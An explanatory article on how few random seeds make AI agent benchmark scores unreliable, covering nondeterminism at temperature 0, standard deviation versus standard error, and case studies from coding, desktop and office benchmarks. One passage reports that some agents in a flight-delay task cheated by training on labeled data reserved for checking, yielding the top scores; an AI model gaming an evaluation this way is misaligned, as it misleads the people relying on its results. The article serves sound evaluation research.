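# Statistical reliability of agent evaluations with few random seeds

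## What a score from a few runs estimates

An evaluation of an AI agent gives the agent a set of tasks, checks which ones it completes, and reports the result as a score. That score depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent, a language model with access to a code repository, receives a bug report and has to change the code until a set of automated tests passes. On the first attempt, the agent edits the faulty function and the tests pass. On the second, with the same model, instructions and code, it edits a different file and the tests fail. An evaluator who made only one of these attempts could have recorded either a success or a failure. Most readers want to know how often the agent completes the task, which neither result shows.

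The same difficulty appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and in robotics, where a robot may pick up a cup nine times and drop it on the tenth try.

A *run* is one complete attempt at one task by one system; roboticists call it a rollout or a trial. A *task* is a single problem with its own test of success, and a *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for scoring them. SWE-Bench-Verified, a common benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks, each a real problem reported in a software project. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The same model in a different scaffold is therefore a different agent, so a score applies to the model and scaffold together.

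A *seed* is a number that starts a random-number generator, but researchers also use the word loosely for one independent repetition of an experiment under new random conditions. A new *training seed* means training the system again from the start and measuring the result, which tests the learning method. A new *evaluation seed* means running a finished system again, which tests only that system. A thousand evaluation runs of one trained system can measure its success rate precisely, but they don't show whether a second training would produce one as good. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a study of algorithms that learn Atari games. They trained each algorithm 100 times on each of 26 games, had every trained network play 100 episodes, and averaged those episodes into one score, which counts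 as a single observation for a claim about the algorithm.

### Where the randomness comes from

Some sources of randomness act only while a system learns, some only when it performs, and several do both.

| Source | How it makes two runs differ | Training or evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The network starts learning from different random numbers | Training |
| Minibatch sampling | Each learning step draws different examples from the stored data | Training |
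| Exploration | A learning agent tries random actions and so gathers different experience | Training |
| Token sampling | A language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution | Mostly evaluation |
| Environment state | Objects start in other positions, or the environment itself contains random events | Both |
| Tool timing | A command finishes late, or a simulator applies an action some steps after the agent chose it | Both |
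| Simulated users | A second language model, playing the customer, words its requests differently | Evaluation |
| Graders | A language model that marks the work gives the same answer a different mark | Evaluation |
| Computer arithmetic | Rounding errors differ with the hardware and its workload | Both |

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested several sources of randomness in training separately. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, an early algorithm for learning video games, in which every random choice had its own seeded generator. When they held everything fixed, five networks trained on the game Breakout had identical weights. They then let one source vary at a time and trained five networks for each. Every source alone made the final scores differ, with a standard deviation between 7% and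 44% of the average. Five networks per source are too few to rank the sources confidently, but scores varied visibly even when only the GPU (the graphics processor that does the arithmetic) was free to vary.

Tiny differences can matter that much because they compound. One different action leads to a different experience, which changes what the network learns and therefore what it does next. Differences also compound in language-model agents, because each new piece of text depends on all the text before it, including tool outputs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of one agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then follow different strategies.

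### Why temperature 0 does not make a run repeatable

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

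A language model often gives different answers to the same question even when it always picks the most probable token, and the differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. In an extreme case from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The errors in a language model are far smaller, and they change the choice of token only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model chose "have" and the texts diverged from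 there.

Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition between identical requests to the scheduling of the GPU's many parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes that explanation. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. They trace the variation to *batching*. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the routines that do the sums split them up differently for small and large batches. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the rounding in everyone's answer. This seems the better account of what a user of a shared server sees, and it fits the experiments of Yuan and colleagues well enough, since they varied the batch size along with the number and type of GPUs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also treats batch size as the source of variation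 when a model runs on a single GPU.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate test workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a program for serving language models. In SGLang's normal mode, 50 trials of one test gave up to 18 different outputs. In its deterministic mode, all the trials gave the same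 output.

Those fixes hold for one machine in one configuration. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the things that change low-level arithmetic, and Nagarajan and colleagues got two different learning curves when they ran their fully deterministic program on two computers. Higher numerical precision reduces this kind of variation. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy varied between combinations with a common 16-bit number format, most of all for models that write long chains of reasoning, but there was almost no variation with 32-bit numbers.

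Fixing the seed at a higher temperature has the same problem. Even if the generator produces the same random numbers, small rounding differences in the probabilities can cause the same number to select a different token.

Many evaluators can't use these controls because they reach the model through a company's server. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (2026) tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (2026) also tells them to omit temperature, and some values return an error. The model provider Cohere offers a seed setting but warns that model updates may invalidate it. Even if the model were perfectly repeatable, the agent would still encounter slow tools and changing websites. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents at temperature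 0 and still got different scores each time.

### What a fixed seed leaves out

If an evaluator manages to make every run identical, that helps with finding bugs and checking exactly what someone else did. It doesn't help estimate how the system performs in general, because every run with that seed is the same random draw.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained a simulated drone to hover, five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. They used their own version of Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, which removes a source of timing noise. In the usual set-up, the learning program and the simulator exchange messages, and an action can reach the simulated robot after a delay that varies. The five same-seed runs ended with identical networks and a final score of 18.43 ± 0.00, while the five runs with different seeds gave 18.08 ± 1.27. Because the same-seed runs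 were identical, they contain no more information about the training method than one run would, and the ± 0.00 measures only how well the software repeats itself. Only the result from different seeds shows what another user, with another seed, should expect.

### From five scores to an interval

To illustrate the basic statistical terms, suppose an agent attempts one programming task five times, each with a different evaluation seed, and scores 54, 64, 62, 62 and 58. Each score is the percentage of 50 tests that the run's code passes.

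The *mean* of the five runs is 60. The *target quantity*, the number the evaluator wants to estimate, is here the average score the agent would get on this task over infinitely many runs under the same conditions. The mean of five runs is an estimate of that number, and five new runs would give a somewhat different one.

The *standard deviation* describes how widely single runs scatter. The scores lie −6, 4, 2, 2 and −2 points from their mean. The squares of these distances add up to 64; dividing by four, one fewer than the number of runs, gives 16, and the square root of 16 is 4 points. (The division is by four because scores lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, and dividing by five would make the scatter look too small.)

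The *standard error* is how far the mean typically falls from the target quantity because of sampling. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 4/√5, or about 1.8 points.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. For five runs and the usual 95% level, the standard method extends the range 2.78 standard errors to either side of the mean, which gives 55 to 65. Under Agarwal and colleagues' definition, 95% of such intervals would contain the true score if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, with new runs and a new interval each time. The interval need not contain 95% of single runs, and one of the five runs above, the 54, lies outside it.

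A procedure's *coverage* is the share of repetitions in which its intervals contain the target quantity, and it should match the stated confidence level. The familiar multiplier 1.96 gives about 95% coverage in large samples. With the five scores it gives a narrower interval, 56.5 to 63.5, but it doesn't account for how poorly five runs estimate the true scatter. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 88% of such intervals contain the target. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data already collected, were also too narrow with three runs.

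### Two meanings of "±"

Papers often print a mean followed by "±" and a second number, which may be the standard deviation or the standard error. The result in the example could appear as 60 ± 4 or as 60 ± 1.8. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so after 20 runs it would have fallen to about 0.9. The standard deviation would still be around 4 points, because it measures the spread of single runs.

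The standard deviation is the right measure for a single run, for instance when someone wants to know how badly one deployment might go. It also suits a comparison of two single-run scores, whose difference has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run. In the example, that is 5.7 points, so a five-point gap between single runs of two agents would be very little evidence that the agents differ. The standard error is the right measure for the means of several runs.

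Even careful researchers mix up the standard deviation and the standard error. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent on SWE-Bench-Verified ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. For Devstral-2, an open model, they got 63.5% ± 1.1% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% ± 1.6% at temperature 0, and they judged the gap of 0.3 points to be well within the noise "given the large standard deviations". Their conclusion is correct, but they should have compared the gap with the standard error of the difference between the two means, which is about 0.6 points. The gap is well below that too. A gap of 1.5 points would still have looked like noise judged by the standard deviations, but judged by the standard error, it would have looked like a real difference. The ± 1.27 in the drone result of 18.08 ± 1.27 is also a standard deviation, as Haridevan and colleagues state in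 their caption. The standard error over their five seeds is about 0.57.

### Why few runs are normal

More runs would shrink the standard error, but they take a lot of compute, especially when each one requires training a new agent. Agarwal and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning studies usually use three to ten runs. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games, using the standard procedure, took more than 1,000 days of GPU time, or roughly four days per training run. Rerunning a finished agent takes less compute, but still a substantial amount. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for 120 passes through the 500 coding tasks, or more than 200 million tokens per pass. They write that most papers, model announcements and leaderboards in that field rely on a single pass.

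## How far scores move between identical runs

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained one reinforcement-learning algorithm ten times and got results that looked as if they came from two different algorithms. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each learning step may change what the agent does. The agent controlled a simulated robot, either Half-Cheetah, which runs on two legs, or Hopper, which hops on one. After tuning the settings, the researchers trained the agent ten times on each robot with different seeds. They randomly split each robot's ten runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (score against training time) within each group.

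On Half-Cheetah, the two average curves were far apart. A t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. On Hopper, the difference was not significant (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the same t and p for Half-Cheetah to four decimal places, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

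All ten runs used the same algorithm and settings, so there was no real difference to find, and the significant result is a false positive. The runs are draws from a single distribution by design, although Henderson and colleagues conclude that changing seeds can "create statistically different distributions". The test is probably part of the problem. The researchers describe it as an average over all of training, so it seems to use scores from throughout the curves, and those scores are not independent. A run that is ahead after 2,000 steps of training is usually still ahead after 2,001. Thousands of points from five runs therefore provide little more information about the algorithm than five final scores would, and a test that counts the points as separate observations gives a p-value that is far too small.

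Counting the possible splits gives a rough check on the published p-value. Ten runs divide into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the most lopsided split would come up by chance once in 126 times (p = 0.008). A test that only reshuffles the ten runs, without assuming how scores are distributed, could never give a smaller p-value, but the published one is a fifth of 0.008.

The experiment shows that the averages of two sets of five training runs can lie far apart, but it doesn't show how often that happens, since the researchers present one split for each of two robots and only one split showed a striking gap. The intervals that Henderson and colleagues give elsewhere are more useful. With five training runs each on Half-Cheetah, the algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 points, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 3,664 to 6,574, while ACKTR averaged 3,888, with an interval from 2,288 to 5,131. Five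 runs left it unclear which algorithm was better. Islam and colleagues advised averaging more than five runs. They also pointed out that several well-known code libraries included tools for finding the best seed, which would let a researcher report a lucky run as typical.

### Ten passes through 500 coding tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues did a much larger experiment with coding agents, repeating the evaluation runs without retraining any model. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds. The researchers wrote the first, nano-agent, as a minimal program that none of the models could have been trained with. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained in it. The researchers ran each pair of model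 and scaffold at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, which gave 60,000 attempts.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, as the mean and standard deviation of the ten passes.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
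| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten passes were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6 scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a team that ran it once could have published either number. The standard deviation is more useful for comparison with other studies, because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, so the gaps here are roughly what standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points would produce. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a similar figure from Shen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments on the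 same benchmark had a median standard deviation of 1.2 points.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation for any of the six pairs, and the standard deviation was higher for four of them. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable. Temperature 0 also changed the scores themselves, with DeepSWE-preview falling from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym.

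Temperature 0 delayed the point at which two attempts at the same task first differed. The median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B. Both are still very early in a run where the agent goes on to read files, run commands and edit code.

In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same task twice in nano-agent at temperature 0. It had to change the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework, so that a program could loop over its pages directly. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. The model then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it guessed the file's path and searched only there. The file was right, but the model inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed.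 In the second, it searched the whole directory, looked more carefully at the code's structure and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to that first difference in wording. This is plausible, but two attempts aren't enough to establish it, because small numerical differences kept arising after token 94 and any of them could have led to the misplaced method. To test this, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each of the two openings and compare the success rates.

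The total score moves by only a point or two because many changes on single tasks cancel out. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. Given five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). The difference, 37.4% of tasks, is the share on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, that share was 27.1%. The largest rise from pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, to pass@5 was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case, but this must be a mistake because DeepSWE-preview's gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points.

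### When there is only one task

When a company uses an agent for only one job, good and bad luck can't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it by editing its training code. They then tested each finished program on a million flights the agents had not seen. The score is the probability that the program rates a random late flight as more likely to be late than a random punctual one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The original program scored 0.7148.

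The researchers combined three scaffolds with two models to make six agents, and ran each agent 52 times under fixed settings. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a span of 0.0095. The median agent's standard deviation across its runs was 0.0107, so scores varied about as much between runs of the same agent as between the six agents. When the researchers compared three-run averages for two agents built on the same model, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

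The variation came almost entirely from what the agents did. Retraining a finished program from the same code changed its score by about 0.0002 in the cases the researchers checked, and the limited number of test flights added an error of about 0.0005. Some of the variation in an agent's score can also come from whether it cheats. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labeled flights meant only for checking its work. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Counting them would raise the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133 and the best score from 0.7695 to 0.8293.

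A difference between models can be real even when scores vary widely between runs. The researchers also ran the three scaffolds with a bigger model from the same family as one of the first two. It averaged 0.0091 higher than the smaller model, a difference of 7.1 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Yet if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

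*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports even wider swings on office work. In its 106 tasks, an agent uses business web applications through a browser. Most tasks involve several applications, and many take more than 100 steps. A run earns points for each part of the task it completes. In three attempts at handling a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70.

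Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases do not show how much scores typically move. Across the four models they tested this way, taking the best of three attempts raised the average score by about 8 points over a single attempt. On the same expense claim, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times. The researchers suggest that it fails in the same way every time, but three runs are too few to tell. An agent that did well on 30% of its attempts would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

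Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to path dependence. They argue that small random differences send runs down different paths when an agent decides which application to open first, how to read an unclear form field or whether to retry a failed step. An agent that spends 50 steps on an approach that doesn't work may have too few left to finish. The researchers rule out the environment as a cause because they restored the same starting state before every run, but restoring the state doesn't control how fast pages load or how a language model grades the open-ended parts of the work.

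### When the system is trained again

Retraining a system can change its score far more than repeating the evaluation does. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried to correct specific mistakes of Holo3, a model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. On a copy of a job-search site, the model acted as if it had already switched on the filter for remote work when it had not. The researchers trained it to click the filter, then measured how often it did so on saved screens from attempts not used in training. Five training runs with different seeds gave success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, none of them close to the mean of 0.53.

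In an earlier draft, they reported from a single run that the model had not made this click on any of the 14 test screens, and they concluded that training could not correct the mistake. They withdrew the claim after the repeated runs. Another correction was much more stable. Teaching the model to declare a task finished after placing an order, instead of continuing to click, had a success rate of 0.97 ± 0.06 across five runs.

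For three of the corrections, Sahu and Pandey collected three batches of training data and trained with eight seeds on each batch. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in each case. On the job-search correction, the choice of training data accounted for 48%, and most of the rest was residual variance that the researchers attribute to nondeterminism in training. In a separate test, they trained twice with an identical configuration and got 0.05 and then 0.86. Three batches are too few to measure the share due to data precisely, but an evaluator who varied only the seed on a single batch would have missed a large source of variation.

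Retesting the same trained model added almost nothing to the variance. This result doesn't apply to full agent runs, because the test required only a single action on a saved screen and small differences couldn't compound.

### An agent whose results barely change

Some agents give nearly the same result every time. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times at low reasoning effort on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary work on a Linux desktop. It got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four of the five, and on six tasks in none. The overall score was 91.62% in four runs and 87.62% in the other. Each task is worth two percentage points, so the two occasional failures must have happened in the same run.

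Extra attempts barely raised this agent's chance of fully solving a task, from 87.2% with one attempt to 88.0% with five, whereas DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym gained 18.5 points on its benchmark.

But Astra didn't do the same thing each time. One task was to clean up a list of movie titles in a spreadsheet. All five runs earned full credit, but they sent the computer 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run, which took 97 seconds, the agent entered formulas for successive rows and returned several times to a paste menu. In the shortest, it filled the whole column with one formula and finished in 40 seconds. Runs can take different paths and still get the same score if the agent is good enough at the task that most paths succeed. Early divergence like that in the Paginator runs is therefore a poor guide to how much a score will vary.

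### Memory, processors and servers

A coding agent installs software and runs programs and tests while it works, so its score also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Scores differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources (p < 0.01). That difference is as large as the widest gap between best and worst passes in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment.

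When Anthropic raised the limits on memory and processing power to three times each task's specification, the share of runs that hit infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score rose by no more than chance could explain (p = 0.40). Up to that point, the extra resources mostly prevented failures that had little to do with the agent's ability. Beyond that, an agent can succeed with approaches that would fail on a smaller machine, so the benchmark becomes somewhat easier. Anthropic recommends that evaluators report their limits, and warns that a two-point lead on a leaderboard might come from stronger hardware or even a luckier time of day.

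Unlike random variation between runs, the effect of a fixed difference in machine resources does not average out with repetition. If one laboratory always uses small machines and another always uses large ones, each can repeat its evaluation a hundred times and get a very precise average, but the gap between the averages will remain. Repetition reveals the effect of resources only if the resources vary from run to run.

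Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since revised 28 tasks in the May 2026 update (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Fixing mismatched resources was among the changes that raised pass rates most. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing limits that did not affect the results. They also gave every task eight hours. Agents now run into fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, which removes some of the noise.

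Server problems can have a much larger effect in a small test. Sahu and Pandey ran the same configuration twice, with five attempts each time. It succeeded in all five attempts in the first run and in none in the second. They traced the difference to a server that reloaded the model before every attempt, and the results became stable once they kept the model loaded.

A change in infrastructure can also alter what an agent does with little effect on its score. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to a few hundredths of a second at most. Screenshots now sometimes arrived before a window had opened, so Astra had to request another. It sent 8.2 batches of actions per task, up from 5.9, and took 99 seconds, up from 90, but its average score only moved from 90.8% to 90.4%.

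### What makes the variation large or small

For a benchmark that marks each task as passed or failed, simple probability accounts for much of the difference between these studies. Suppose an agent solves a given task with probability p. The variance of the result on that task is p(1 − p), which is zero if the agent always or never succeeds and largest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. If attempts at different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the whole score is

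√(average of p(1 − p) over the tasks ÷ number of tasks).

Two agents that both average 60% on 100 tasks can differ in how much their scores vary between runs. If one agent always solves the same 60 tasks and never the other 40, its score doesn't change. If the other has an independent 60% chance of solving each task, its score has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points.

The formula fits the coding results well. Over five attempts per task, Devstral-2 in nano-agent both passed and failed on 27.1% of tasks. Depending on how p is spread over those tasks, this implies a standard deviation between 1.0 and 1.2 points for one run of 500 tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.1. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the formula gives 1.2 to 1.4 against a measured 1.5, a difference within the error of an estimate from ten runs. Independent luck on each task can thus account for most of the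 movement in these scores.

How far a score moves between runs depends as much on the number of tasks as on the agent. Astra's score on the desktop tasks had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, equal to the highest in the coding experiment, even though Astra got the same result every time on 48 of the 50 tasks. On 500 tasks with the same mix, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 points. An evaluator who shortens a benchmark to save money can therefore expect a less stable total score, even from a very consistent agent.

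An agent's average score is a weaker guide to how much its results vary. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more consistent, and Devstral-2 did vary less in nano-agent, where it solved 63.5% of tasks, than in R2E-Gym, where it solved 34.9%. But the smallest standard deviation in their experiment came from Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, where it solved only 16.4% of tasks. Scores vary less when few tasks lie at the edge of an agent's ability, which can be true of an agent that fails nearly every task as well as one that solves nearly every task.

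The scoring rule also affects how much scores vary between runs. SaaS-Bench has both a partial-credit score and a strict score, which counts a task only if every part is correct. The three attempts at the staff grievance task that earned 0, 6 and 19 points would all score zero under the strict rule, and so show no variation. A benchmark can therefore look very stable just because every agent scores close to zero on it.

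Scores on longer tasks may vary more, since there are more points at which runs can diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both expect this, but neither group tested it directly. Shi and colleagues write that variation is lowest on simpler tasks in a single application, but only seven of their 106 tasks use just one. Extra length can add variation to a pass rate by making a sure success less certain, but it can also reduce variation by turning an occasional success into a near-certain failure.

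When a system is retrained, how much its scores vary depends heavily on what it has to learn. Sahu and Pandey got steady results when the correction was one fixed action and unsteady ones when the model had to click a particular place on the screen. They found the same order with a second model, although its clicks were much more reliable. Henderson and colleagues found that the learning algorithm PPO averaged about 3,000 points on Half-Cheetah, with a 95% interval 2,245 points wide, and about 2,700 on Hopper, with an interval 258 points wide. Both tasks had the same number of runs, so a researcher who had measured the spread on Hopper would have badly underestimated it for Half-Cheetah.

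## Deciding what the result should hold for

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once and completes 50. The uncertainty in that 50% depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A company that will give the agent exactly these 100 jobs every night only needs to allow for luck in the runs. A company with other jobs of the same kind must also allow for the choice of tasks, since another 100 might have been harder. A developer who wants to put the same model into a different scaffold needs to know whether the score would be similar there, and a researcher who recommends the training method needs to know whether a second training run would produce an equally good model. The two companies can roughly estimate their uncertainty from the 100 results, but the developer and the researcher can't, because all the results come from one scaffold and one training run.

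### These tasks, or others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models. According to NIST's online summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

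A short derivation shows why. Let *p* be the agent's chance of completing a given task, and suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population and runs each one N times. For a single task, the share of successful runs has variance p(1 − p)/N, because averaging N independent runs divides the variance of one run by N. The task is also a random draw, so *p* itself varies from task to task. By a rule called the law of total variance, these two sources add up. The score averages M tasks, which divides both by M:

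variance of the score = (variance of task success rates)/M + (average within-task variance)/(MN)

The standard error is the square root of this. If the claim covers only the M tasks in the benchmark, their success rates are fixed, so the between-task term drops out. With one run per task, the remaining term is the formula that fitted the coding agents' scores in the previous section.

For example, suppose an agent always completes 30% of the tasks in a population, never completes another 30%, and has an even chance on the remaining 40%. Its mean success rate is 0.5. The variance between tasks is 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15, because 60% of the tasks lie 0.5 away from the mean. The average variance within tasks is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. With 100 tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

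| Claim | 1 run per task | 5 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This system on these 100 tasks | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| This system on new tasks of the same kind | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Five runs per task cut the error for the fixed tasks by more than half. For new tasks, they reduce it only from 5.0 to 4.1 points, and no number of runs on the same tasks can bring it below 3.9. Spreading the same 500 attempts over 500 different tasks would reduce it to 2.2.

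Treating 500 runs on 100 tasks as 500 independent observations gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too small for a claim about new tasks and too large for a claim about these 100 tasks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the fixed-task claim is appropriate only when the particular tasks matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a set of important open problems. Most benchmarks are supposed to measure an ability that extends beyond their questions, so he criticizes evaluations such as Terminal-Bench that report only the variation between runs. The formula for the new-task claim assumes that tasks are drawn at random, but people select benchmark tasks, often because they are hard to solve or easy to grade. The interval therefore applies to tasks that would have passed the same selection, which may differ a lot from a user's own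 work.

### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the between-task variance divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variances. In the example it is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same tasks. When the ICC is 1, every task always gives the same result, so repeating runs is pointless. An ICC of 0 means that the tasks are all equally hard for the agent and their results differ only by chance.

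Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured the ICC for language models with search tools and for some without in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). They used the 165-question validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. Most models attempted each question 64 times. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, so differences between tasks and differences between runs each accounted for a sizeable share of the variance in every case.

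The lowest ICC came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of attempts correctly. GPT-5 reached 44.2% on the same questions, with an ICC of 0.63. Its ICC was higher because its success rate differed much more from question to question. The reported figures imply that the variance within questions roughly doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09, so GPT-5's results were less consistent across repeated attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC as a gain in consistency. Their advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises therefore seems mistaken. The variance within questions, which they also recommend reporting, is a better measure of consistency.

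Having few runs also inflates the estimated ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the between-task variance from the spread of the observed task averages, which includes some random variation between runs. With two runs per task in the worked example, the spread would be 0.15 + 0.10/2 = 0.20, and the estimated ICC would be 0.67 instead of 0.6. Their estimates fell as they added trials, and they concluded that an evaluator needs 8 to 32 trials or more. This bias seems to explain most of the fall. Starting from the 64-trial figures for GPT-5 on GAIA's three levels, the bias alone would produce two-trial estimates of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.69, which match the values they got. Subtracting the within-task variance divided by the number of runs from the spread of the task averages corrects the bias.

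Even 64 runs of each question leave a lot of uncertainty about new questions. GPT-4o scored 22.7% on the 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level, with a 95% interval from 14.0% to 31.4%. Treating all 3,392 attempts as independent would narrow the interval to about 21% to 24%. Mustahsan and colleagues give the formula for that narrower interval early in their paper, but the intervals in their results correctly allow for the choice of questions.

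### A coding benchmark where task choice dominated

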